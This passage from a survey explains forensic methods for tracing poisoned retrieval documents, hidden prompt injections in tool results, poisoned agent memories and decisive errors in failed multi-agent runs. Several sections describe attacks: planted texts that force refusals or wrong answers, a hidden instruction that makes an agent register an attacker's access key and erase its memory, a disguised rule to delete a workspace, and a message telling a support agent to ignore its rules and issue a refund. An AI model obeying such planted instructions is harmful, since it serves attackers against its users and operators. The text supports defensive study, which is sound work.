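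An attacker who knows about RAGForensics might add a sentence to each planted text claiming that it leads to the correct answer, or include the correct answer itself. Accuracy stayed at 96.4% or above against both tricks. A more basic limit is that the method works only when the attacker wants a particular answer. If the attacker would accept any wrong answer, the planted texts may not support the one a user reports, and the judging model then has nothing to match them with.

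### Scoring a wider set of candidates

Another weakness of RAGForensics is that its judging model has to read the attacker's text. In *Who Taught the Lie?*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), largely the same team, tested it on four attacks they had set up to make the assistant refuse to answer. RAGForensics missed most of the planted texts, and the refusals mostly continued after the team deleted the ones it had found. They think instructions inside the planted texts misled the judging model. The table gives the results on Natural Questions for RAGForensics and the team's new method, RAGOrigin.

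| Attack | Planted texts that RAGForensics missed | Attack success after deleting the texts RAGForensics flagged | Planted texts that RAGOrigin missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, simpler version | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Jamming | 61% | 68% | 0% |
| BadRAG | 79% | 78% | 0% |
| Phantom | 79% | 90% | 0% |
| AgentPoison | 80% | 93% | 0% |

RAGOrigin first narrows the database to a shortlist. It ranks all the documents by their similarity to the question and divides the ranking into blocks of K. Starting at the top, the assistant's model answers the question from each block alone, and another model checks whether the result matches the reported answer. The search stops once half of the blocks tried so far have failed to reproduce that answer. Suppose K = 5 and the planted refund pages are among the top ten documents. The first two blocks produce the reported answer, "90 days", and the next two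 produce "30 days". Two of the four blocks have now failed, so the shortlist is the top 20 documents.

Looking only at the top five would be risky, because a planted page ranked seventh moves up when somebody deletes the pages above it.

Every document $u$ on the shortlist then gets three scores. Embedding similarity, $\text{ES}(u)$, is the closeness of its vector to the question's. Semantic correlation, $\text{SC}(u)$, measures how well a language model can predict the words of the question after reading the document. Generation influence, $\text{GC}(u)$, measures how strongly the document leads a model to the wrong answer:

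$$\text{GC}(u)=\frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{j=1}^{|r|}\log P(r_j\mid u,\,q,\,r_{<j})$$

$q$ is the question, $r$ is the wrong answer, $|r|$ is its length in tokens, and $r_{<j}$ stands for the tokens before the $j$-th. If the model gives each token of "90 days" a probability of 0.9 after reading one page and 0.1 after reading another, the pages score about −0.1 and −2.3. Providers of rented models often don't reveal these probabilities, so a small open model computes them in place of the assistant's own model. Even one with half a billion parameters worked well.

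The three scores have different scales. RAGOrigin converts each one to the number of standard deviations above or below the shortlist's average, and takes the mean:

$$\text{RS}(u)=\frac{\overline{\text{ES}}(u)+\overline{\text{SC}}(u)+\overline{\text{GC}}(u)}{3}$$

Finally, RAGOrigin uses k-means clustering to split the shortlist into two groups by this responsibility score, and flags the higher-scoring group. This avoids having to choose a threshold or guess how many texts the attacker planted. But the split always produces a higher-scoring group, even when the database contains no planted texts, so RAGOrigin needs a separate check for errors that no attack caused. The forced split also explains why a version that considered only the top five documents missed 80% of the planted texts in the Phantom attack. Even if all five are planted, at least one falls in the lower-scoring group and isn't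 flagged.

Zhang and colleagues tested RAGOrigin with nine attacks on five question sets, collecting 100 wrong answers for each combination of attack and question set. RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3% of the genuine texts and missed under 1% of the planted ones. It remained at least 98% accurate when they enlarged the database to 16.7 million texts. ContextCite and AttriBoT, two general tools for finding which passages a model relied on, were only 53% to 76% accurate on Natural Questions. Tracing one wrong answer took about two seconds on a machine with eight graphics processors, compared with about 1.3 seconds for answering a question. Each trace cost at most $0.0004 in fees for the rented model.

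The team also ran tests that imitated the conditions of a real investigation. Databases change, so they added ten relevant texts per question after the wrong answer but before the trace. Users may not report a wrong answer word for word, so the team had a language model paraphrase it. They also simulated an attacker inside the company who deletes every text with the correct answer. Accuracy was at least 98% in each of these tests. The team then tried planted texts that work only in combination, such as one that names different chief executives for different years and another that tells the model which year to use. Accuracy was between 96% and 100% even though the method scores documents separately, perhaps because both texts closely resembled the question.

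Like RAGForensics, RAGOrigin is limited to attacks with a particular aim, and it handles single questions rather than longer conversations. Both methods also depend on honest reports. Someone who wanted to sabotage the shop could report the correct answer, "30 days", as wrong, and either method might then flag the genuine refund pages because those pages produced the answer. Zhang and colleagues recommend that a person review the case before anyone deletes anything.

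### Hidden instructions in tool results

An agent also reads web pages, emails and reviews fetched through tool calls, and an attacker can hide an instruction in any of them. An instruction hidden on an outside web page counts as an attack through the input rather than data poisoning, but the investigator still has to find where it came from. A tool result can be long and mostly genuine, so the investigator may need to find the specific passage as well as the document.

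*PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) finds the planted passage inside a text. It divides the text into short segments, placing a boundary where the meaning changes sharply from one word to the next. A detector, which is a language model trained to recognise planted instructions, then narrows the search by checking the text from the start up to different points. With eight segments, it might find the first four clean, the first six contaminated and the first five clean, which points to the sixth. PromptLocate removes that segment and repeats the search until the detector finds no more contamination. Checking each segment alone works less well because an instruction may be split between several. In one test, the detector missed 63% of contaminated segments when it checked them individually.

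Attackers often follow a planted instruction with data for it to act on. The detector misses this data because it contains no instruction, so PromptLocate also examines the text after each planted instruction. If a small language model assigns the remaining text a lower probability when a passage is included, the passage probably doesn't belong there.

Jia and colleagues tested the method on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks for agents. The method marked 73% to 96% of the attacker's words, and 86% to 98% of the words it marked were the attacker's. The attacks' success rates ranged from 23% to 92% before the marked words were deleted, and were 6% or less afterward.

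Another test used reviews of 30 products. Each product had seven genuine reviews and three by an attacker who had split one instruction between them. PromptLocate flagged at most 1% of the genuine reviews and missed at most 4% of the malicious ones. When the same detector was applied to each review separately, it flagged 44% to 68% of the genuine reviews and missed 32% to 64% of the malicious ones. Since each review belongs to a user account, the shop would also know which accounts to investigate. But PromptLocate assumes that somebody already knows the text contains a planted instruction.

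An investigator who has only a strange action in a log needs to work backwards from it. Yao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTracer*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to download some software and upload it to a code repository. A hidden instruction on the download page makes the agent register the attacker's access key and later erase its own working memory, between the steps the user asked for. An auditor who notices only the erased memory needs to find the key as well, or the attacker will keep access.

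AgentTracer builds a graph from the part of the log between the user's request and the strange action. The nodes are the request and the things the agent read or changed, and the edges are tool calls. The agent's written reasoning shows which item led to which call. A language model compares each call's action, target and any conditions with what the user authorised. AgentTracer then follows the unauthorised calls back as far as they go. If the trail ends at outside content, it reports an attack and names the source. Otherwise, it doesn't report an attack, because the agent may have misunderstood the request or made an error.

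Yao and colleagues mixed logs of successful attacks with 1,800 ordinary requests and 9,000 ordinary tool calls. AgentTracer found the exact line where the planted text entered in 93% of attacks from one collection and 95% from another. Some of its errors arose because agents also strayed from the request when no instruction had been planted. AgentTracer needs a log of the agent's reasoning, and it cannot trace attacks that change the agent's answer without causing a tool call.

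### Harmful entries in an agent's memory

Some agents keep notes from earlier sessions and retrieve them later, so the damage can come weeks after the attack. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) describes a case in which an attacker disguises a command to delete the agent's workspace as a maintenance rule. The agent mistakes the rule for a user preference and stores it, then retrieves it in a later session and deletes the files. An auditor has to trace the deletion back to the stored rule, and then trace the rule back to the step that wrote it.

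Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, look for the responsible entries by deleting each retrieved memory in turn and rerunning the request. For a memory $m$, the score is

$$\text{CMIS}(m)=h(q,y)-h\bigl(q,\,f(q,R(q,M\setminus\{m\}))\bigr)$$

where $q$ is the request, $y$ the harmful result, $M$ the whole memory, $R$ the search and $f$ the agent. The function $h$ is 1 for a harmful result and 0 otherwise, so a memory scores 1 if the harm disappears without it. MemAudit combines this with a second score that rises when a memory contradicts others on the same subject, and deletes the memories with the highest totals.

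The test attack, MINJA, plants memories through ordinary conversation with the agent. In a simulated shop, it diverted requests for a toothbrush to the attacker's chosen product 80% to 83% of the time. When 15% of the memories were planted, MemAudit's deletions reduced this rate to zero for all three models tested. With either score alone, the attack still worked 45% to 50% of the time. The published setting gives 60% of the weight to the reruns, and changing this to 40% or 80% left the attack working in 29% to 40% of cases. In this test, $h$ also checked for the attacker's product by name, but a real auditor would have to work out the product from the incident.

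MemAudit fails when there are more planted memories. When they made up 24% of the shop's memory, the attack succeeded 80% to 87% of the time after the audit, about as often as before it. Deleting one planted memory makes no difference if others support the same action. Rose and colleagues raised the same objection to unlearning one data owner at a time. The planted memories also agree with one another, so they no longer stand out as contradictions. Tan and colleagues suggest that restoring an earlier copy of the memory may then be better than picking out entries to delete.

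Reruns also take a lot of computation. *DriftGuard* (2026) points out that testing K memories this way takes K replays of the whole trajectory, each with newly generated actions. If an agent retrieved ten memories for a 15-step task, investigating a single failure could take up to 150 steps.

*MemoryDojo* (2026) distinguishes persistence, where the agent retrieves the memory entry that first contained the planted content, from propagation, where later sessions copy that content into new entries or rewrite harmless ones to include it. After propagation, deleting the original entry leaves the copies in place. *MemoryDojo* identifies the original entries by comparing the memory before and after the session in which the attack took place, so an investigator using this method needs snapshots of the memory from both times.

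An agent's own account of where a memory came from is weak evidence. According to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), language models cannot reliably tell which source a piece of text came from once several sources share the same context. Cryptographic signatures can expose a memory entry that someone inserted from outside. But *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) notes that they do not help when the agent reads a malicious rule in a retrieved document and stores it through its own authorised route. The signature is then valid, so the investigator has to trace the document the agent was reading when it wrote the entry.

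## Finding the decisive error in a failed run

If the shop's refund page is correct and the assistant still quotes 90 days, there may be no planted document to find. The investigator then needs failure localization, which means finding the error that made the run fail. Most research on it concerns multi-agent systems, in which language-model agents with different jobs pass messages to each other. A wrong number can go through several agents before it reaches the customer, so the agent that wrote the bad reply often isn't the one that made the mistake.

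Much of this work builds on Who&When, a dataset of failed runs released in 2025. The release included a formal definition of the decisive error, failures labelled by experts, and the first scores for how well language models matched those labels.

### The definition and its hard cases

The definition compares the failed run with an imagined one in which somebody corrects a single mistake. Let $Z(\sigma)$ be 1 if a run $\sigma$ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Suppose agent $i$ makes a mistake at step $t$. Replace that action with a correct one and call the resulting run $\sigma^{(i,t)}$. As Guo, Long and Zhang (2026), in *BLADE*, explain, the steps before the correction stay the same and the later ones adjust to it. The mistakes that would rescue the run are

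$$C(\sigma)=\{(i,t)\;:\;Z(\sigma)=1\ \text{ and }\ Z(\sigma^{(i,t)})=0\}$$

and the decisive error is the earliest of them:

$$(i^*,t^*)=\arg\min_{(i,t)\in C(\sigma)} t$$

Suppose the shop replaces its single assistant with a team of agents, and the customer with the 60-day-old kettle asks for a refund.

| Step | Agent | Action | Mistake? | Would correcting it rescue the run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
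| 1 | Coordinator | Asks for the purchase date and the refund period | No | |
| 2 | Order agent | Reports the right date but the wrong colour of kettle | Yes | No |
| 3 | Policy agent | Fetches the current page: 30 days for refunds, 90 for exchanges | No | |
| 4 | Policy agent | Reports that the refund period is 90 days | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Coordinator | Asks the checker to compare this number with the page | No | |
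| 6 | Checker | Approves the number without opening the page | Yes | Yes |
| 7 | Writer | Tells the customer that the kettle qualifies | No | |

Correcting the colour would not have prevented the failure. If the policy agent had reported 30 days at step 4, the checker would have approved that number just as carelessly, and the customer would have got the right answer. If the checker had opened the page at step 6, it would have caught the error. So $C(\sigma)$ contains steps 4 and 6, and the decisive error is the policy agent's at step 4.

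The writer isn't at fault, because it correctly passed on what the others told it. The definition has to require a mistake. Otherwise the last step would nearly always qualify as the decisive error, since replacing the final reply with the right answer would rescue almost any failed run. Somebody therefore has to judge what each agent should have done with the information it had.

The definition fails when two independent mistakes are each enough to make the result wrong. Suppose a customer returns a kettle that cost £40 and a toaster that cost £25. One agent reads the kettle's price as £50, another reads the toaster's as £20, and the writer adds them up and offers £70 instead of £65. Correcting only the kettle's price gives £60, and correcting only the toaster's gives £75. Both totals are wrong, so $C(\sigma)$ is empty and the definition identifies no step, even though the run contains two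 obvious mistakes. An investigator would have to look for the smallest set of corrections that together fix the result, which here is both.

In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) examined 143 annotated runs from the TRAIL dataset and found that 81.1% had more than one marked error, with an average of about four. These figures suggest that failures with one clear cause are the exception, though they don't show how often a run had two independent errors that were each fatal.

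Some runs fail because the agent stops too soon. Naagarajan and Streif studied agents that serve simulated airline and shop customers in a test called τ-bench, where success depends on the final state of a database. They looked for the earliest change to the database after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. Only 66 of 596 failures, or 11.1%, contained such a change. In the others, the agent gave up or handed the customer to a human while it could still have completed the task. The usual convention is to label the point where the agent gave up as the decisive error.

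This test is stricter than Who&When's definition, which requires only that correcting the mistake would have rescued the run, not that the mistake was irreversible. Under Who&When's definition, giving up can be a decisive error, but so can an earlier step at which the agent neglected the task. The share of failures with a point of no return varies widely. It was 2.3% for one model serving shop customers, 36.4% for the same model serving airline customers, and 87.4% for another model handling telephone-company support.

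Even when a step meets the definition, it may not be the best one to repair. The policy agent's misreading at step 4 could be an isolated mistake, but a checker that never opens the page will let through every later misreading. The shop would probably gain more by fixing the checker, although the policy agent made the decisive error under the definition. Finding the earliest mistake shows where the failure began, which helps assign responsibility but does not necessarily show how to prevent the next failure.

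### How far experts agree

Who&When contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Of these, 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of agents, and the other 126 come from teams that an algorithm assembled. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the responsible agent and the decisive step, or about 27 minutes per failure. They were uncertain about 15% to 30% of their annotations, so a method may be right when its answer differs from the label.

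*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that a failed run often has no single correct label. For the paper's dataset, MP-Bench, three experts independently read 289 logs and marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure. All three agreed on only 16.2% of the marked steps. Two experts marked another 27.8%, and just one marked 56.1%. One reason is that people expect different strategies. An expert who thinks an agent should search the web before writing code will mark a step that another expert considers acceptable.

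MP-Bench keeps all these opinions and ranks the steps by how many experts marked them, so a developer can begin with the steps that every expert considers faulty. To test a language model, In and colleagues run it three times on the same log, rank the steps by how often it picks them, and compare this ranking with the experts'. The score runs from 0 to 1 and gives the most weight to the top-ranked steps. On the hand-built systems, the best single model scored 0.44, against 0.13 for random guessing. On the automatically assembled ones, whose runs are much shorter, it scored 0.79 against 0.31. Combining models from different companies improved the results further.

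In and colleagues conclude that language models looked bad at this task because earlier tests accepted only one answer. This is only partly convincing, because a score of 0.44 is well above chance but still far from the experts' ranking. The experts also received no guidance on what counted as a faulty step, so some of their disagreement may come from the vague question.

Experts can agree much better when the question is narrower. Annotators for *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) looked for the earliest mistake responsible for the final failure, ignoring mistakes that the agent later repaired. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.91 for 400 customer-service runs. It fell to 0.67 for 86 programming runs, which averaged 120 steps and were about four times as long.

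Votes also don't measure whether a step meets the formal definition. All three experts might mark the wrong kettle colour in the seven-step run because it is plainly false, even though correcting it would not have helped the customer. MP-Bench's ranking gives a sensible order for inspecting steps, but it doesn't establish which step caused the failure.

Another way to allow for more than one agent being at fault is to label a set of agents, as in Aegis, a dataset of multi-agent conversations. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that results then depend heavily on the scoring method. With partial credit, blaming every agent in every conversation scored 49.2%, about the same as the language model GPT-4.1, which scored 50.0%. When only the exact set counted, blaming every agent scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%.

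### Having a language model read the log

The Who&When paper tests three ways of using a language model to find the decisive error. In the simplest, the model reads the whole log at once and names an agent and a step. In the second, it reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it judges to be a decisive mistake. In the third, it decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this on that half until one step remains. For a log of 64 steps, these methods take one, up to 64, and six judgements respectively.

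Each method has a weakness. A model that reads everything at once can overlook a detail in a long log. One that reads step by step can't see what happens later, so it might stop at step 2, where the kettle is the wrong colour, without learning that the colour made no difference. A model that halves the log can't return to the other half if it picks the wrong one at the start.

The best results in 2025 were only 53.5% for identifying the responsible agent and 14.2% for identifying the exact step. On the hand-built systems, the best score for the step was 8.8%, below the 12% that Naagarajan and Streif calculate for always naming the last step without reading the log.

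Training a model specifically for the task helped. *AgenTracer* (unrelated to AgentTracer, which traces unauthorised tool calls back to hidden instructions) describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained on labelled failures. Its developers produced and labelled these failures by rerunning systems and planting faults. The model outperformed much larger general models on Who&When by up to 18.18%.

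Newer general models have also improved the scores. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reran the three original methods with 2026 models and compared them with a new method. The table gives its results with GLM-5.2 on all of Who&When and on 300 text runs from a newer dataset, Who&When Pro.

| Method | Who&When: agent | Who&When: step | Pro sample: agent | Pro sample: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
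| Whole log at once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| Step by step | 46.7% | 27.2% | 66.3% | 69.0% |
| Halving | 54.9% | 31.5% | 60.7% | 64.3% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 85.4% | 80.3% |

When the model read the whole log, it named the right step 17.9% of the time and was off by exactly one step another 28.8% of the time. In those near misses, it may often have found the right place but miscounted. Guo and colleagues used a different model, which chooses a step from a list instead of writing a number. It was right about 42% of the time on the same 184 runs when it read the whole log at once. The models also differ in other ways, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from counting.

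DeFA first works out which steps depend on which earlier ones, for example because a calculation uses a number from a search. The language model then lists steps that may violate the task's requirements and traces where each problem came from and what later steps did with it. Finally, it considers whether the agent could have acted correctly at each of these steps, and whether doing so would have led to success. This is the counterfactual in the formal definition, but the model only predicts the outcome, and checking that prediction requires a rerun.

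One of the Who&When failures shows how the links help. The task was to count the films that appear in two rankings. At step 12, an agent retrieved a table with *Demon Slayer* in tenth place. At step 16, another agent left that film out and included the one below it, and at step 19 the system answered five instead of six. The links run from step 12 to step 16 to step 19. Comparing the table with the second agent's list shows that this agent introduced the error. DeFA attributed the failure to step 16, as the experts had.

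To test whether the links matter, Deng and colleagues hid them from the model in the last stage but showed it the same candidate steps. Accuracy at identifying the exact step fell from 52.7% to 40.2%. In 16.8% of the runs, the labelled step never reached the last stage, so the model could not choose it. Length remains the biggest obstacle. DeFA found the right step in only 17.2% of the longest Who&When runs, which have 33 to 130 steps.

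Guo and colleagues look more closely at how each agent uses the information it receives. In one of their examples, a program correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the US presidents' birthplaces that are farthest apart, but the next agent misread the output as Honolulu and Quincy, and the error went into the final answer. Their method, BLADE, picks out the most important handovers between steps and classifies each by whether the receiving agent used the information faithfully, misread it, relied on it without checking, passed on an existing error, or repaired one. BLADE then uses these classifications to help choose the decisive error, which can still be at any step in the log.

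BLADE found the exact step in 31.0% of the hand-built runs and 54.0% of the automatically assembled ones, compared with 24.1% and 50.0% for the same model reading the log without the extra analysis. Listing the dependencies alone improved results inconsistently, so most of the benefit came from examining how agents used the information. That examination suits the kettle example, in which the policy agent received the right page but reported the wrong number.

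### Why scores on planted errors are higher

Both methods do better on most of *Who&When Pro*, which describes 12,326 failed runs, each made by exactly replaying the start of a successful run and then injecting an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), *Who&When Pro* includes only injections that turned success into failure.

Injecting an error into a successful run gives much more reliable labels than an expert's opinion, because the original run shows that a better action at that step led to success. It also excludes the harder cases, where the run was already bound to fail before the error or needs two corrections. The 80.3% that DeFA scored on Pro therefore applies to failures with a known cause. Many of the sampled runs are also short, and the scoring accepts more than one answer for some of them.

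Injection can also leave clues that have nothing to do with diagnosing a failure. Xu and Gao examined two of Pro's agent systems that record the agents' written reasoning. They trained a simple classifier on word frequencies and gave it the reasoning from one step at a time, without the task or the other steps. It found the injected error in all 311 runs of ALFAgent, which plays a text-based game, and in 95.2% of 3,276 runs of the other system. GPT-4.1, given the whole log, found 58.8% of the errors in ALFAgent.

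ALFAgent has an even simpler clue to the error's location. The steps after the injection contain no written reasoning, so the last step with reasoning is the planted error in 310 of the 311 runs. Models that Xu and Gao trained on these labels scored at least 99.7%. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps and left the error where it was, those models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. Scores for general models without this training fell by at most nine points, so the clue mainly casts doubt on the scores of specially trained models.

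Guo and colleagues found more direct leaks in Pro. In the Magentic-One runs, a progress record keeps a copy of each instruction, and in 636 of 811 runs the one instruction that differs from its copy is the planted error. Two other systems explicitly mark the injected turns. They deleted these fields before testing BLADE, which then scored 80.9%, 56.6% and 65.4% on the three systems.

Even without the leaks, BLADE's evidence is much more informative about planted errors than natural ones. In Pro's Magentic-One runs, which contain planted errors, a step where BLADE found that an agent had misused information was the decisive error 59.5% of the time, compared with 11.9% in Who&When's natural failures.

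Xu and Gao saw a similar difference in AFTraj, a dataset that mixes natural and planted errors. A classifier that read only the current step found 65.7% of the planted errors and 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%. Both scored 50.3% overall because of the dataset's mix of planted and natural errors. The two kinds of error also came from different tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

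Natural failures can also mislead if their labels follow a pattern. In three of the τ-bench groups that Naagarajan and Streif tested, always naming the last step as the decisive error was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. This was because most of those runs ended with the agent giving up, and the labeling convention marks that point as the error. No method they tested beat this rule on those groups. For failures with a verified point of no return, the rule did little better than chance.

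Some of the apparent errors on these runs came from confusion over which step to name. One model often named an early cause when the label marked the step where the agent gave up. Explaining this labeling convention to the model raised its accuracy from 41% to 85% on one group of airline runs and from 5% to 31% on another.

Naagarajan and Streif recommend reporting how far a method exceeds the best rule that ignores the content of the log. By that standard, recent progress on Who&When is real. On the automatically assembled systems, BLADE scored 54.0%, while always naming the first step would be right 15.9% of the time. On the hand-built ones, BLADE scored 31.0%, compared with 12% for always naming the last step. BLADE still names the wrong step in more than two-thirds of the hand-built runs, so it is more useful for choosing where to look than for establishing what happened.

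### What the log leaves out

Reading a log more carefully cannot recover information that was never recorded. Suppose the shop's log contains the agents' messages but not the pages they fetched, and the policy agent reports a refund period of 90 days. The log would look the same whether the agent misread a correct page or accurately reported a page with the wrong number. Localization could attribute the error to the policy agent in both cases, although in the second the fault is in the database.

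In *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?*, Han (2026) studied this problem with a team of agents that had to choose between two verdicts, BETA and DELTA. Two independent reports, each with a weight of two, supported BETA. Two reports, each with a weight of three, supported DELTA, but they were copies of the same news story, so under the rules they counted only once. The correct totals were therefore four for BETA and three for DELTA.

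In one run, the step that admits reports broke the rule and counted both copies, which put DELTA ahead six to four. The team still answered BETA, because the agent that combined the reports noticed the duplication and counted the story once. The public transcript was equally consistent with the admission step having worked properly, and only that step's internal log could show whether it had. An investigator who examines only failed runs would have missed this error because the answer was correct. In Han's main experiment, the team still answered correctly in 43 of 72 runs with a broken admission step.

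Han proposes three possible conclusions about whether a system broke one of its rules. A violation is supported if the system broke the rule in every possible run that fits the records, and ruled out if it broke the rule in none of them. Otherwise the conclusion is "unknown". A missing record doesn't count as evidence that something did not happen. Losing records can therefore turn a firm conclusion into "unknown" but can never reverse it, because it can only add to the runs that fit. Under this method, the messages-only log of the kettle run leads to "unknown" for a misreading by the policy agent.

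To test how much internal records help, Han broke one rule in each of 288 runs and asked a language model to identify it. The model identified 26.4% of the broken rules from the agents' public messages and final action, and 63.2% when it also had the internal records. The internal records always showed when a required report had failed to reach an agent, but the model still missed most of the errors in admitting reports and updating shared information.

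The model was also too confident. In 768 test cases, Han removed the records needed to reach a conclusion, so the right answer was "unknown". The model gave a definite answer in 576 of them. When the prompt explained what evidence each conclusion required, the model did so in only 53 of the 533 cases it completed. With the same prompt, the model kept its conclusion after irrelevant records were removed in all 287 completed cases on Han's benchmark, but in only 13 of 28 cases on another team's system. An investigator can't assume that a prompt that works on one system will work on another.

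Researchers have begun to collect more complete logs. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) presents TraceElephant, a dataset with 220 failed runs whose traces are meant to be fully observable. Even these traces may lack the record an investigator needs. Han checked 156 of the dataset's multi-agent runs for four kinds of violation in how agents deliver, admit, store and act on information. The records did not establish a violation in any run. They ruled out one narrow kind of delivery failure in nine runs and left the other 147 unresolved.

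## Testing a diagnosis by rerunning the system

Even a complete log records only what happened, but whether an error was decisive depends on what would have happened if that step had gone differently. To test this with counterfactual replay, the investigator restores the system to a recorded point, changes one step, reruns the rest, and compares the outcomes. Tests that remove suspect training examples or memories work on the same principle, but they change the data instead of a step.

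### Why reading the log is not a causal test

Someone reading a failed run looks for a mistake that could explain the result, but successful runs contain mistakes too. An order agent that often reports the wrong colour will do so in many failed runs, whether or not that mistake contributed to the failures.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a finished transcript isn't enough to distinguish a cause from something that merely accompanies it. In their example, the designers of a collection of simulated attacks on agents had put the attack in the response of an online service in 84.6% of the tasks. Among the runs where the attack worked, it had arrived that way in 84.9%, almost the same share, so the high figure doesn't show that agents trust services too readily.

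A reader can also blame an agent for an answer that no agent gave. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes 25 runs of Magentic-One in which the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the coordinating agent, and the experiment's script then printed a final answer. The dataset labels the coordinating agent as at fault in four of these runs and another agent, usually the one that browses the web, in the other 21.

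### Correcting one step at a time

*AgenTracer*, from 2025, describes an early automated form of counterfactual replay. A language model receives the failed run, any error messages and the correct solution. Starting at the first step, it proposes a small correction that doesn't give the solution away, and the system reruns from there. If the run still fails, the model moves on to the next step. The first correction that leads to success marks the decisive error. The seven-step kettle run would still fail if the model corrected the colour at step 2, but it would succeed if the model corrected the refund period at step 4, so the method would identify step 4 as the decisive error.

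The developers used this search and planted faults to collect more than 2,000 labelled failures from six agent systems, then trained a model on them. Without access to the correct solution, the model found the exact step in 20.7% of Who&When's hand-built runs and 37.3% of its automatically assembled ones.

The published procedure reruns each correction only once, so a correction can appear to work by luck. Suppose one rerun in ten would succeed without any correction. After the search has tested ten steps that had nothing to do with the failure, the chance that at least one rerun has succeeded by luck is $1-0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. In that case, the search would stop too early and identify the wrong step as the cause.

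### How much reruns vary

Chance plays a large part in whether a run fails. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 536 failures from three multi-agent systems working on web tasks. They set the model's temperature to zero, which is supposed to make it choose the most probable output every time. Even so, rerunning a task from the start produced the same failure only 68.0% of the time. They also reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 39 failed at least once.

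Some of the variation between runs comes from the model. Shah (2026) explains in *Causal Agent Replay* that providers process requests in batches of different sizes, which changes how the arithmetic rounds. External services can also respond differently. In one of Luan and colleagues' cases, Wikipedia answered a request in the original run and refused the same request in the rerun.

To reduce the variation, Luan and colleagues built SymTrace, which records every response from a model or tool. During a replay, it feeds these responses back to the system up to a chosen step and then lets the system run live. This raised the rate at which the same failure recurred to 80.8%. The gain was larger when more of the run came from the recording, but most replays reused only two or three steps.

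With this much variation, a run that succeeds after a correction might have succeeded without it. Restarting up to three times without a correction repaired 6.9% of the failures. Asking the agents to reflect on their failed answer before retrying repaired 4.3%, and adding advice from a separate critic repaired 3.7%. In one task, the agents had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. The web pages they retrieved didn't contain the observations, but in one rerun they still gave the accepted answer of 30%, while admitting that they were relying on general weather patterns.

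The investigator therefore needs to rerun the original step as well as the corrected one. Suppose the shop restores the kettle run to step 4 and reruns it 20 times with the policy agent's original report of 90 days. It fails 14 times, because the checker sometimes opens the page and catches the error. The shop then does 20 reruns with a corrected report of 30 days, and 5 fail because the writer miscounts the days since the purchase. The failure rate drops from 0.70 to 0.25, a difference of 0.45, with a standard error of

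$$\sqrt{\frac{0.70\times 0.30}{20}+\frac{0.25\times 0.75}{20}}\approx 0.14$$

An approximate 95% interval for the difference in success rates runs from 0.17 to 0.73, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the size of the effect is still uncertain. With five reruns on each side and the same success rates, the standard error would be 0.28 and the interval would include zero. A single corrected rerun would prove little, because the original step also leads to success 30% of the time.

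### Causal Agent Replay

Shah bases a general method on this comparison of probabilities. At each step $k$, the agent draws its action from a policy, $\pi(\cdot\mid s_k)$, which gives the probability of every possible action in state $s_k$.

*AgenTracer* puts a corrected action into the run, but Shah's basic test only makes the agent decide again. The test keeps the recorded actions before step $k$, draws a new action at $k$ from the same policy, and lets the run continue. Shah repeats this many times, compares the distribution of outcomes with the original outcome, and reports the result with a confidence interval. A large shift means the original outcome depended on a decision that could easily have gone another way.

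Redrawing a step also reruns every later step, which makes it hard to locate the error. Suppose the policy agent misreads the page at step 4 in 30% of reruns, the checker never opens the page, and the other agents make no mistakes. Redrawing step 4 lowers the failure rate from 100% to 30%. Redrawing step 1, 2 or 3 lowers it by the same amount, because the policy agent then gets another chance at step 4. Redrawing step 5, 6 or 7 changes nothing, because the wrong number is already in place. Shah therefore chooses the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero, and calls it the point of commitment, which in this example is step 4.

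Shah's rule selects the latest step that matters, while the decisive error is the earliest, so the two can differ. If the checker opens the page in half of the reruns, redrawing step 6 also prevents the failure in half of them, and the rule selects the checker's step even though the policy agent made the decisive error.

Redrawing also can't detect a mistake that the agent makes every time. If the policy agent always misreads the page, redrawing never changes the outcome, so no step seems to matter. The same happens when the agent correctly reports a page that is wrong. Shah's method has four other operations for such cases: forcing a particular action, replacing a tool's result, editing the history the agent sees, and switching to another model. The shop could force a report of 30 days to test the policy agent's reading, or replace the retrieved page to test the document. If the recorded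 page gives 90 days and replacing it with one that gives 30 makes the run succeed, the page is at fault, regardless of who wrote it or why.

Shah demonstrates the method on an attack in which a customer's message tells a support agent to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The replay finds the step where the agent decided to give the refund, rather than the later step that issued it. The report shows what the agent had read at that point, including the planted instruction, but a person still has to recognise the attack.

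### Sharing responsibility between steps

Some failures require two mistakes. Suppose the kettle reply is wrong only if the policy agent misreads the page and the checker approves the number, and each mistake occurs independently in 30% of reruns. If the investigator keeps one mistake and redraws the other step, the failure rate falls from 100% to 30%, so each step has an effect of 0.70. These effects add up to 1.40, but redrawing both steps lowers the failure rate only to 9%, a combined effect of 0.91.

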